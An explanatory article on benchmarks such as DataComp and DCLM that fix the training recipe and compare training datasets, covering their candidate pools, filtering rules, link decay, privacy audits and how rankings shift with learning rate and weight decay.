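# Benchmarks that fix the training recipe and vary the data: DataComp, DCLM and the case of hazard filters

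## Why a benchmark would freeze the model and vary the data

DataComp (2023) and DataComp-LM (DCLM, 2024) are machine-learning benchmarks that rank training data. DataComp covers captioned images, and DCLM covers web text. In most machine-learning benchmarks, the organisers publish a dataset and researchers compete to build the model that does best on it. In these two, the organisers fix the model and the training method, competitors submit training sets, and the set that produces the best model wins. This is a *fixed-recipe benchmark*, where the recipe is everything about training except the data: the model's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts it, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment) and the number of steps. Competitors have so far filtered mostly for quality. The same design might also work for ranking *hazard filters*,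 which remove documents containing dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, before training begins.

### The confounding problem

Suppose one laboratory trains a model on dataset A, another trains a model on dataset B, and the first model scores higher. If the first laboratory also had a newer architecture, a better learning rate or more computing power, any of these could explain the gap, so the scores don't show that A is the better dataset. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, describes this problem as common in research on training data. Researchers tend to evaluate new filtering methods on the same tests but with different models. The developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma also release their models without the training sets, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparison with only one thing changed.

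Image models supply a case with numbers, though it takes some background. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, presented CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs, each consisting of an image from the web and the text that accompanied it. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Training takes a batch of N pairs at a time. Of the N² ways to match an image with a text, N are real, and training pushes the vectors of the real matches together and those of the other N² − N apart. With u for image vectors and v for text vectors, all scaled to length one, the loss for image i is

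−log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every text in the batch and τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. A mirror-image term does the same for each text. OpenAI used batches of 32,768, so every image had 32,767 wrong captions to reject.

A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories without labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot classification. The tester writes a caption for each category ("A photo of a boxer, a type of pet"), encodes the captions, and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the best CLIP model got 76.2% right, compared with 11.5% for an earlier system, Visual N-Grams. Radford and colleagues warn against reading this gap as a comparison of methods, because CLIP had ten times the data, nearly a hundred times the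 computation per prediction, probably over a thousand times the training computation, and a type of network that did not exist when Visual N-Grams came out. For a closer comparison, they trained a smaller CLIP on the dataset Visual N-Grams had used, which kept the data fixed while changing the method. This model matched the older system's ImageNet score within a day on one processor.

DataComp fixes the training recipe and varies the data. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) lists results for OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and for LAION-2B, a public collection of 2.3 billion pairs, that show what happens when the recipe varies too. In the table, "samples seen" means the number of training examples processed, counting repeats, and ViT-g/14 is a larger image encoder than ViT-L/14.

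| Training set | Image encoder | Samples seen | Training compute (multiply-accumulates) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pairs | ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 75.5% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-g/14 | 34 billion | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 78.5% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 73.1% |

LAION-2B's 3.0-point lead in the first two rows comes from its larger training recipe. The third row shows that under the small recipe, LAION-2B scores 2.4 points lower than OpenAI's pairs (73.1 − 75.5). Moving LAION-2B to the large recipe adds 5.4 points (78.5 − 73.1), which more than offsets that deficit. Without the third row, a reader would credit the lead to the data. Even the two small-recipe runs are not an exact match, because different groups ran the training, each with its own code. A fixed-recipe benchmark removes that difference too by making everyone run the same code.

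A benchmark with a fixed recipe measures the effect of changing the data *under that recipe*. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which compares language datasets by training reference models on each with one shared procedure, cautions, "Holding a component fixed does not make it neutral." Its recipe came from trial runs on two web datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and may suit those two better than the rest. Retuning the recipe for each dataset would reintroduce confounding, even though it seems fairer, because the ranking would then depend partly on how hard researchers had searched for each dataset's best settings.

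### Text, tokens and filters

Pretraining is the expensive stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict each next token, a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained each of their models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens. No one writes or checks that much text for training, so most of it comes from the web, very often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that publishes a fresh copy of a large part of the web about once a month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). DataComp and DCLM both draw on this archive. DCLM uses the text of the pages, while DataComp uses images with their alt text, the short description that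 a page carries for readers who cannot see the picture.

Raw web crawl makes poor training data, so a large part of building a dataset is choosing what to keep. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues began with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text and ended with 570 gigabytes, roughly 400 billion tokens. They kept pages that resembled collections they already trusted and removed near-duplicates. The first step is an early case of classifier-based filtering, in which the builder trains a small model to distinguish examples of text worth keeping from ordinary web text, uses it to score every page, and keeps the pages above some threshold. The result depends on which examples and threshold the builder chooses. Neither choice is obvious, so the builder has to test them by training a model on the filtered data.

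A benchmark for comparing training data has to freeze the test as well as the training, because the same model can score differently depending on how it is tested. In a zero-shot test, a language model gets an instruction and a question. In a few-shot test, the prompt first gives some solved examples, with no further training; "5-shot" means five of them. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more, with the same weights and training data throughout. CLIP scores also depend on the test setup. Radford and colleagues gained almost five points on ImageNet by rewording and combining captions, twice the gap between OpenAI's pairs and LAION-2B in the matched comparison.

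### The four steps

The procedure for a competitor is nearly the same in both benchmarks.

1. **Pick a scale.** A compute scale is a preset combination of model size, training length and pool size. One training run in DataComp takes between 4 and about 40,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chips, and one in DCLM between 26 and 7,300 hours on the newer H100.
2. **Build a dataset.** In the filtering track, competitors choose from a candidate pool that the organisers supply. An open-data track also admits outside material.
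3. **Train.** The competitor runs the organisers' code on the dataset with the settings for that scale.
4. **Evaluate.** The finished model takes a fixed battery of tests, 38 of them in DataComp and 53 in DCLM, and its results become the dataset's score.

The third step requires deciding what "the same training" means for datasets of different sizes. Gadre and colleagues fix the number of samples seen rather than the size of the dataset, because how much to discard is one of the main choices in designing a filter. At DataComp's largest scale, with 12.8 billion samples, training passes twice over a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs and four times over one of 3.2 billion. A stricter filter therefore leads to more repetition, and the benchmark tests whether the benefit of the filtering outweighs it.

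Both papers measure the compute for a training run in arithmetic operations, but they use different units. Li and colleagues use the common estimate 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For the DCLM scale named 7B-1x, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 138 billion, or 5.7 × 10²¹ operations. Gadre and colleagues count each multiplication and addition pair as one multiply-accumulate, so their figures must be doubled to compare them with DCLM's.

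### Earlier contests

This design is older than either benchmark. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering* (Koehn, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition at the Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers gave competitors a German-English corpus from the web with a billion words on its English side. Most of it was bad. One inspection found that only 23% of the sentence pairs were acceptable and that 41% paired sentences that did not belong together. Seventeen organisations submitted 44 sets of quality scores, with one score per sentence pair. The organisers took the best-scored 10 million and 100 million words from each submission and trained two translation systems on every selection, one neural and one of the older statistical kind, with the same settings each time. They measured the translations by BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human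 translation. When the same neural system was trained on 10 million words from each submission, scores ranged from 6.6 to 28.6.

Using two systems also showed how much a ranking can depend on the recipe. With 10-million-word selections, an entry from the US Air Force Research Laboratory beat one from Canada's National Research Council by 2.1 points on the statistical system (21.9 against 19.8) but lost by 6.9 on the neural one (13.8 against 20.7). This is only one pair, picked from a long table, but the swing is large.

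The contest that gave the idea a name came three years later. In The Batch's *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng announced the first Data-Centric AI Competition, run by two companies, Landing AI and DeepLearning.AI. Entrants received a fixed model and 1,500 handwritten Roman numerals, and could return up to 10,000 images, as *How We Won the First Data-Centric AI Competition*, an interview with one of the winning teams, recounts. They could correct labels, add awkward cases or generate variants of existing images. By the close in September 2021, 489 individuals and teams had submitted 2,458 datasets. The supplied data gave an accuracy of 64.4%, and the top three entries reached between 86.0% and 86.4%, according to Ng's letter *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!*

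That contest led to DataPerf, a suite of data benchmarks that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. In *DataPerf*, Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022) report that automated selection and augmentation of images did best in the 2021 contest, although they had expected entrants to win by fixing wrong labels. They also found the contest expensive to run, because every submission meant training a model, so they kept DataPerf's tasks small. In the speech task, competitors choose at most 25 or 60 clips to train a simple classifier that recognises spoken keywords. In a data-cleaning task, they rank images by how likely each is to harm the classifier. The score is the share of images that someone must inspect and correct, in that order, before the classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have if trained on clean data. A random order required 51.75%, and MLCommons reported that the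 winner of the 2023 round needed 11.58%.

In a third DataPerf task, competitors divided a budget among several data sellers. One of the two winning teams used brute force, submitting repeatedly until it could tell from the server's scores which single seller to spend everything on. The rules did not forbid this, and any leaderboard of this kind has the same weakness. MLCommons conceded that the approach was impractical, and indeed a real buyer gets no such feedback.

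### What DataComp and DCLM added

The first addition was size. The 2021 contest stopped at 10,000 images, while DataComp's pool holds 12.8 billion image-text pairs and DCLM's holds 240 trillion tokens. Methods that work on a small, tidy collection may not work on a large, messy one. Gadre and colleagues point out that many earlier techniques for choosing subsets seem to scale poorly, and that researchers had often tested them on data that had already been cleaned. Filtering at web scale can also reduce the compute needed to train a good model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM's baseline dataset came close to Llama 3 8B on a standard exam-style test, with less than a sixth of the training compute.

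The other addition was a range of compute budgets, with four scales in DataComp and five in DCLM. This was partly to widen access, and Ilharco (2023), in *Announcing DataComp*, invited entries from people with a single graphics processor. The range also lets researchers check whether a filter that performs best at a small scale still does so at a larger one, which was barely possible in the earlier contests.

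The design has since spread to video. *VidaForge* (2026) compares ways of choosing clips by training two families of video model from scratch, with three runs for each choice. Models train for one pass over a mixed set of about 580,000 clips or two passes over a selected half, so the number of samples seen is the same, as in DataComp. The study also trains on randomly drawn halves, because a gain from the selected clips could otherwise be due to repeating any smaller set.

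## The candidate pools and the rules for choosing from them

In the filtering track, the candidate pool limits how well any entry can do. DataComp's pool is called CommonPool and DCLM's is DCLM-Pool. The organisers cleaned CommonPool before releasing it and left DCLM-Pool close to its raw state.

### CommonPool

Gadre and colleagues built CommonPool by collecting links to images and then discarding pairs in several steps.

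| Step | Image-text pairs left |
|---|---|
| Find distinct pairs of image link and alt text in Common Crawl | 88 billion |
| Try to download a random part of them | 40 billion attempted |
| Keep the images that arrive | 16.8 billion |
| Remove explicit or toxic pairs | 13.6 billion |
| Remove near-copies of test images | 13.1 billion |
| Draw the released pool at random | 12.8 billion |

The links come from Common Crawl's metadata files for 2014 to November 2022. When the same link and text appeared more than once, the organisers kept one copy. They did not look at the images at this stage, so one picture hosted at two addresses counts as two pairs. Only 42% of the attempted downloads succeeded, because many links were dead and some servers limited the rate of requests.

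Two classifiers then removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs. Detoxify, a language model that detects abusive text, scored each caption from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, obscenity and four similar categories, and the organisers dropped any pair whose caption scored above 0.1 in any category. They chose this threshold by reading samples, and noticed that the model performed poorly on innuendo, acronyms and some languages. To filter the images, they trained a small network on 682,000 examples, roughly half of them explicit. On a sample of 40,000 images it flagged 14.4%, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5%. This safety filtering happens before the competition begins, so competitors cannot undo it, and the benchmark does not compare it with any alternative.

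Removing near-copies of test images took out another 3% of the downloads. The last safety step was face blurring, which removes no pairs. A face detector marked each face, and the organisers' download tool blurs those areas by default. In a check on 3,293 images, the detector found every clearly visible face in 90.5% of the images that had any. Blurring lowers accuracy only slightly on DataComp's tests, which mostly concern recognising objects and scenes. In one comparison at medium scale, ImageNet accuracy fell from 28.7% to 28.2%. Gadre and colleagues expect blurring to harm models more if they have to generate faces.

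Blurring faces affects which images are worth keeping. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an account of one team's DataComp entry, describes a filter that drops any image where faces fill more than 40% of the area, because much of it is blurred. A filter tuned on CommonPool may therefore discard portraits that would be useful in a collection with visible faces.

Apart from these steps, the organisers left poor data in the pool for competitors to find. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of DataComp's filtering, notes that the builders of the LAION datasets also removed very short captions and very large or small images at this stage. CommonPool keeps these, along with many duplicates. When Gadre and colleagues removed near-identical images from the 128 million pairs of the medium pool, between 29.6 million and 99.8 million pairs remained, depending on how similar two images had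 to be to count as duplicates. Training on the smallest of these sets gave an ImageNet accuracy of 22.7%, compared with 17.6% for the unfiltered pool. The benefit mostly disappeared when they had already filtered the pool in other ways.

Each pair comes with an identifier, the link, the caption, the image's original dimensions and two *CLIP scores*. A CLIP score is the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the image and the caption, and indicates how well the two match. The organisers computed the scores for the whole pool in advance with OpenAI's models, so a competitor can rank all 12.8 billion pairs by score without processing any images. The pools for the smaller scales are random subsets of the larger ones.

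### DCLM-Pool

For DCLM, Li and colleagues took all 5.1 million archive files that Common Crawl published from 2013 to 2022 and extracted the text of every page, which gave them 200 billion documents with 240 trillion tokens. They left out 2023 and later because they expected those crawls to contain a lot of text written by language models and wanted to hold back some of the web for future use.

The organisers extracted the pool's text from Common Crawl's original HTML with a tool called resiliparse, instead of using the extracted text that Common Crawl supplies. With the same quality rules applied to both, models trained on resiliparse's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on DCLM's main average, where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100. Another tool did about as well but ran eight times slower. The choice of extraction tool therefore affects scores even in this "unfiltered"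 pool, and the rules let competitors return to the HTML and extract the text differently.

The organisers removed almost nothing else. They supply tools for finding test questions in the data but did not remove the questions. They also did not treat personal information or sensitive content specially, because they wanted the pool to stay representative of the raw web. Any protection comes from Common Crawl, which honours deletion requests and obeys robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may fetch from a website. Each file in DCLM-Pool corresponds to exactly one Common Crawl file, so the organisers can apply later deletions to the pool.

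This lack of cleaning is an advantage when comparing hazard filters. Dangerous text that Common Crawl collected before 2023 should still be in DCLM-Pool. If the organisers had removed it in advance, as they removed explicit images from CommonPool, a comparison would show little difference between good and bad hazard filters.

### What competitors may do

An entry in DataComp's filtering track is a list of identifiers for the image-text pairs a competitor has chosen. Competitors cannot rewrite captions or crop images, but they can give a pair more weight by listing its identifier several times, so that the model trains on it more often.

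Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, show how much the weighting can matter. Their method gives each pair i in the medium pool a score sᵢ and then draws pairs at random, with a chance proportional to

exp(sᵢ − α·nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of times the pair has already come up and α is a penalty for repetition. With α at 0.15, every draw cuts a pair's later chances by about 14%. The most favoured pairs end up in the training set as many as 56 times. Using the same scores to keep the top fifth of the pool, with equal weight for each pair, gave 35.9% on ImageNet. The weighted draw gave 40.1%. The average over all 38 tests moved much less, from 37.1% to 37.5%, so most of the gain was specific to ImageNet and a few related tests.

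Competitors may not run any code on the test images or look at how a model performs on them, even in aggregate, but they may use the names of the test categories and the labelled training images that accompany many of the tests. For example, Gadre and colleagues allow a filter that searches captions for "triceratops", an ImageNet category. One of their own baselines keeps captions that contain ImageNet category names, and another keeps images that resemble ImageNet's training images. Shechter and Carmon train their scoring model to favour pairs that improve a CLIP model's results on the training sets of test tasks. The rules allow all of these methods, so a high score partly reflects how closely a dataset matches these particular tests and is weaker evidence that the data would suit some other purpose.

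Both benchmarks also let competitors filter with models trained on outside data. Without this allowance, using DataComp's supplied CLIP scores would break the rules, since OpenAI trained those models on its own private collection. But the allowance also lets in a good deal of outside knowledge. Several leading entries use DFN, a filter made by refining a CLIP model on a large, high-quality private dataset. When Shechter and Carmon compared their result with the leaderboard, the best earlier entry scored 38.2% on ImageNet, and the best that used only public resources scored 34.6%. Some of that 3.6-point gap may come from better private data for training the filter, rather than a better idea for filtering.

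The problem is sharper in DCLM because entries can contain new text. Li and colleagues accept any processing pipeline that starts from the pool, including one in which a language model rewrites the documents. A model that has memorised textbooks could turn a spam page into a textbook chapter, and the entry's score in the filtering track would then reflect outside data. The rules ban this but set no measurable limit, so the organisers have to judge when a rewrite has brought in outside data. DataComp's organisers don't have to make this judgement because they accept only identifiers.

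DCLM has some further requirements:

- Competitors must document the main components of the entry.
- The dataset, or working code that reproduces it, should be freely available. The organisers may accept an entry without either but mark it on the leaderboard. DataComp only encourages publication.
- Competitors must prepare the data with the organisers' script, which shuffles all of it. Nobody can gain an advantage by choosing the order in which the model sees the documents.
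- Test data may serve only for evaluation and for removing test questions from the training set.

The open-data tracks keep the training and test rules but let competitors use data from outside the pool. In DataComp's version, competitors can add existing datasets or build their own, as long as they include no test images. They must state what safety steps they took, and the organisers may run their own checks and disqualify an entry. DCLM's version accepts any freely available source, and competitors must report how much weight they gave each one.

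### How much a filter can throw away

Since each scale fixes the number of training examples, the size of the pool determines how strict a filter can be before the model starts seeing the same data again. If a filter keeps a share *s* of the pool, and the pool is *r* times as large as the training budget, then

passes over the data = 1 / (s × r)

DataComp sets *r* to 1 at every scale, so the pool holds as many pairs as the model will see. In DCLM, *r* is about 57 at all five scales. At the smallest scale, the pool has 469 billion tokens and training uses 8.2 billion. At the largest, the pool has 15.7 trillion tokens and training uses 276 billion.

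| Share of the pool kept | Passes in DataComp | Passes in DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.18 |
| 1.6% | 63 | 1.1 |

A figure below 1 means training ends before the model has seen all the filtered data. In DataComp, any filtering causes repetition unless the competitor adds outside data. The best baseline at the largest scale kept 1.4 billion of 12.8 billion pairs, so its model saw each pair about nine times. Shechter and Carmon report that most filters keep the top 15–20%, so the model sees each pair five to seven times.

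To measure how much repetition hurts accuracy, Gadre and colleagues discarded pairs at random, which shrinks the dataset without improving it. Random subsets never beat the full pool. Losing a moderate share made little difference, but accuracy dropped substantially when only a small fraction remained. When they ranked pairs by CLIP score, keeping roughly the top 30% worked best. At stricter thresholds, the gain in quality no longer made up for the repetition. The 30% figure therefore depends partly on DataComp's ratio of candidates to training. Someone with ten times as many candidates and the same amount of training could use a much stricter threshold, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of web images worth training on.

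DCLM's competitors can discard 98% of the pool before repetition sets in. This matters because good text filters turn out to be very strict. DCLM-Baseline, the organisers' own dataset, has 3.8 trillion tokens out of 240 trillion, or 1.6%, which is almost exactly where repetition would begin. (The match is only rough at the smaller scales. Part of the reduction comes from removing duplicates, and a small random sample of documents has fewer of them.)

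Li and colleagues tied the size of the pool to the scale of the competition rather than give everyone the full 240 trillion tokens. They wanted a level start, since a bigger pool takes more resources to process and yields better data, and they wanted to reflect realistic limits on downloads and storage. They also wanted to avoid rewarding methods that work only at small scale. If competitors at the smallest scale had the largest scale's 16-trillion-token pool, they could keep less than 0.1% of it and still fill their 8.2-billion-token training budget. Such a filter might top the leaderboard by picking out a tiny amount of excellent text. Applied to all of DCLM-Pool, however, a 0.1% filter would leave at most 240 billion tokens, far short of the trillions that large models train on. Holding the ratio of pool size to training budget constant keeps data about equally scarce at every scale.

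None of this would matter much for a hazard filter that removed only a few per cent of the text. In DCLM, other documents from the pool would replace the removed ones, and the model would still train on no document twice. A drop in its score would then suggest that the filter had removed useful documents, since repetition could not be the cause.

### A fixed pool that shrinks

DCLM distributes its text directly, while DataComp distributes links to its images. Gadre and colleagues considered the image collection too large to archive and also held back the raw images for safety reasons, so each competitor has to download them from the websites that host them. The organisers don't guarantee that the images will stay online or unchanged. They publish a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, so that competitors can detect a replacement. The hash can't restore a missing image,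 but it guards against *data poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful training examples, here by swapping the image behind a known link.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, tried to download the small pool of 12.8 million pairs in April 2025, about two years after its creation. They could not get 21.4% of the images, all of which had been available when the organisers built the pool. Dead links caused 35.4% of the failures. Servers refused access in another 19.0%, and some of those images still opened in a browser, which suggests that the sites were blocking the download tool. More than half of the missing images came from websites where every download failed.

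Shechter and Carmon did better with the medium pool, downloading 119 million of 128 million pairs, a loss of 7%. Both pools are random samples of the same collection and are far too large for chance to explain the difference. The download date could explain it, and so could the connection, since Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own server may have caused some of their errors. Two teams that enter the same scale may therefore be choosing from noticeably different pools.

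Link-based datasets can decay much further than this. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a collection of German academic web documents that its creators also release as links. In August 2026 they could still download 36% of the HTML pages and 40% of the PDF files. They set conservative limits on request rates and retries, and the source is different, so these figures do not predict CommonPool's future losses, but they do suggest that those losses could grow beyond a fifth.

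Pairs that can no longer be downloaded can affect comparisons by as much as the differences between leaderboard entries. For a fair comparison with earlier entries, Shechter and Carmon took the identifier lists that other teams had published, dropped the pairs they could not fetch, and repeated the training on the rest. The other teams' accuracy was between 0.1% and 1% lower than originally reported. Shechter and Carmon's dataset had an average score over 38 tests that was up to 1.3 points behind the best leaderboard entry, but only 0.3 behind the best entry they retrained on the shrunken pool. A later competitor who compared a new filter with the originally reported scores would therefore underestimate it.

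Retraining the old entries is a sound remedy, but it requires a full training run for each entry and works only for teams that published their lists, which DataComp does not require. It also cannot correct any bias in which images disappear. Hong and colleagues found that missing images had slightly higher CLIP scores, more faces and larger dimensions than surviving ones. The differences were small, but they mean that the pairs most filters would select are slightly more likely to be lost.

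### Personal data in the pools

Hong and colleagues downloaded the small pool to find out how much personal information had survived the organisers' cleaning. They extracted the text from each image, ran automatic detectors over it and the captions, and inspected the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences and social security numbers, as well as birth certificates and passports belonging to children. They also confirmed 168 résumés and cover letters by matching each one to a real person's online profile or to news coverage. Since the small pool is a random thousandth of CommonPool, they estimate that the full pool holds between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés and cover letters. The true number is probably higher, because they searched only for certain keywords and many people have no public profile to match.

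To check the face blurring, they ran Amazon's commercial detector on 100,000 images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where DataComp's detector had found none, and manual inspection confirmed a real human face in 854 of these. Extrapolated to all of CommonPool, this gives an estimated 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces, though most of these faces are very small. Such misses were foreseeable, because in the organisers' own check the detector missed faces in almost a tenth of the images that contained them. Users can also turn the blurring off, and the published face positions make it easier to extract the faces.

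Consent is also a problem. Gadre and colleagues state that their collection respects robots.txt. Hong and colleagues found that the download tool obeys instructions attached to individual images but ignores the robots.txt file that covers a whole site. Common Crawl obeyed those files when it gathered the links, but that was before 2023, when many sites began adding restrictions aimed at AI training. The organisers describe CommonPool as a research artifact and advise against using it in products, yet they released the index under a licence that permits commercial use. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

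People can ask the organisers to remove an entry, but they first have to discover that they are in the pool, and a removal does not affect copies that others have already made. Removals also change the pool, which the benchmark needs to keep fixed. LAION-5B, an earlier collection that overlaps heavily with CommonPool, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and its developers released a version without the detected links in August 2024. CommonPool was still available for download in April 2025. DCLM-Pool has a milder version of this problem. Its text stays available when a website closes, but any deletion that the organisers carry over from Common Crawl changes the pool for later competitors.

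## The frozen training recipe and whether data rankings survive a change of recipe

DataComp and DCLM rank datasets under one recipe per compute scale. Developers who adopt a winning dataset will usually train on it with their own recipe, so the ranking helps them only if it holds under that recipe. The DataComp and DCLM papers both tested this and found mostly stable rankings. A later study found that a small change in learning rate can reverse the order of two datasets.

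### The frozen settings

DataComp trains every model from scratch with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of OpenAI's CLIP code. The settings depend only on the scale.

| DataComp scale | Image encoder | Learning rate | Warm-up steps | Batch size | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ViT-B/32 | 0.0005 | 500 | 4,096 | 3,125 |
| Medium | ViT-B/32 | 0.0005 | 500 | 4,096 | 31,250 |
| Large | ViT-B/16 | 0.0005 | 500 | 8,192 | 156,250 |
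| Xlarge | ViT-L/14 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 90,112 | about 142,000 |

In "ViT-B/32", B is the size of the network and 32 is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts each image into. During warm-up, the learning rate rises gradually to the value shown. Gadre and colleagues followed the CLIP paper for the three smaller scales but reduced the batch size to suit ordinary hardware. At the largest scale, they raised the batch size to keep many processors busy and doubled the learning rate.

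Batch size matters more for CLIP than for most models because CLIP learns to pick out each image's caption from all the captions in its batch, and this puts some datasets at a disadvantage. Gadre and colleagues built a medium-scale dataset with equal numbers of images for each of 1,203 kinds of object by repeating the rare ones many times. Training broke down, and ImageNet accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 17.6% for the unfiltered pool. They suspect that copies of the same pair often landed in one batch, where the loss counts a copy's caption as a wrong answer even though it is correct. If so, the low score is partly due to CLIP's loss, and a different training objective might have worked better on the same data.

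DCLM trains a decoder-only Transformer, the standard design for language models, with the OpenLM codebase. Every entry uses the same GPT-NeoX tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model reads sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| DCLM scale | Learning rate | Weight decay | Warm-up steps | Batch size (sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 0.003 | 0.033 | 2,000 | 512 |
| 1B-1x and 3B-1x | 0.003 | 0.033 | 5,000 | 256 |
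| 7B-1x and 7B-2x | 0.002 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 2,048 |

Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training, which makes the model less likely to memorise its data. For the two smallest scales, Li and colleagues took settings that earlier researchers had tuned on recent research papers, news articles and OpenLM's own source code. For the 7B scales, they tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay on an early version of DCLM-Baseline, which gave their own dataset an advantage. The advantage was probably small, because the CORE score, DCLM's main average over 22 tasks, only varied between 43.8 and 44.8 over a tenfold range of learning rates.

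The organisers also changed the recipe partway through their research. They compared C4 and three other existing datasets before the tuning, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.33. Those scores can be compared with one another but not with later ones.

### Why the number of samples is fixed

Both benchmarks fix the number of samples seen, so halving a dataset doubles the passes over it. Gadre and colleagues rejected the more obvious rule of comparing only datasets of equal size, because the real constraints are the amount of raw material to filter and the computation available for training. Their benchmark fixes those instead. Fixing the number of passes would have been no better, since a dataset twice as large would then get twice the training.

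Gadre and colleagues' random subsets of the pool show how much the rule costs small datasets.

| Share kept at random | Passes | ImageNet accuracy, medium | ImageNet accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| 50% | 2 | 17.1% | 45.3% |
| 25% | 4 | 15.5% | 44.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 10.7% | 42.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 13.5% |

Training for ten passes over a tenth of the pool lowers the score by 6.9 points at medium scale but by 3.3 at large scale, where that tenth is still 128 million pairs. A filter that keeps 10% of the pool therefore has a smaller loss from repetition to make up at large scale.

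Part of the harm from repeating data comes from the training recipe. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports on language models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained for 252 billion tokens with different amounts of repetition. At the default weight decay, the CORE score was 55.0 after one pass over the data and 48.9 after ten passes over a smaller set. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 52.3 and slightly lowered the one-pass score, to 54.7. More than half of the apparent harm from repetition therefore came from using a weight decay suited to fresh data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising weight decay tenfold made single-pass training worse at every compute budget but cut the estimated penalty for repetition by about 70%. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), researchers typically optimise recipes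 for a single pass, and several other details can be retuned for repeated data.

Strict filters can thus score worse under a frozen recipe both because their data repeat and because the settings handle repetition badly. DCLM's larger pools mostly avoid this problem. DataComp's ranking may favour looser filters than a developer who tuned for repetition would choose. However, the evidence on weight decay comes from language models, and CLIP may respond differently.

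### The organisers' own checks

Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on three datasets under five settings. C4 is filtered web text, and RedPajama mixes web text with curated sources such as Wikipedia. When they changed the learning rate, they adjusted the weight decay to keep the product of the two constant. The table gives CORE scores.

| Setting | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM-Baseline | RedPajama's lead over C4 | DCLM-Baseline's lead over RedPajama |
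|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Learning rate × 0.1 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Learning rate × 10 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Weight decay × 0.1 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Weight decay × 10 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The order is the same in every row. Li and colleagues add that the gaps grow as the settings improve, which is true of the first two rows but not of the whole table, because each gap is widest under a setting other than the default. The order does not always hold on DCLM's broader average over all 53 tasks. DCLM-Baseline leads throughout, but C4 scores higher than RedPajama, 12.0 to 11.9, when weight decay is ten times the default.

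The same table shows why a benchmark has to freeze the recipe. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth, with the matching rise in weight decay, lowers DCLM-Baseline's score by 3.9 points, nearly as much as its lead over RedPajama. A laboratory that trained DCLM-Baseline at the low rate and RedPajama at the high one would measure 26.3 for DCLM-Baseline and 26.0 for RedPajama, and conclude that the two were equally good.

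In a second check, Li and colleagues tested whether the benefits of better data and better settings add together. At the 7B-1x scale, they trained models with and without their main quality filter, at a low and a higher learning rate. They also report accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%.

| Learning rate | CORE, unfiltered | CORE, filtered | MMLU, unfiltered | MMLU, filtered |
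|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 38.3 | 41.0 | 25.4% | 29.2% |
| 0.001 | 39.7 | 44.1 | 25.5% | 38.3% |

They describe the two improvements as orthogonal, or independent of each other. The filter helps at both rates, and combining the two improvements gives the best result. But the filter adds 3.8 points on MMLU at the low rate and 12.8 at the higher one, so its benefit depends heavily on the recipe. A weak recipe can hide most of the value of good data, especially on a test where the model scores barely above guessing.

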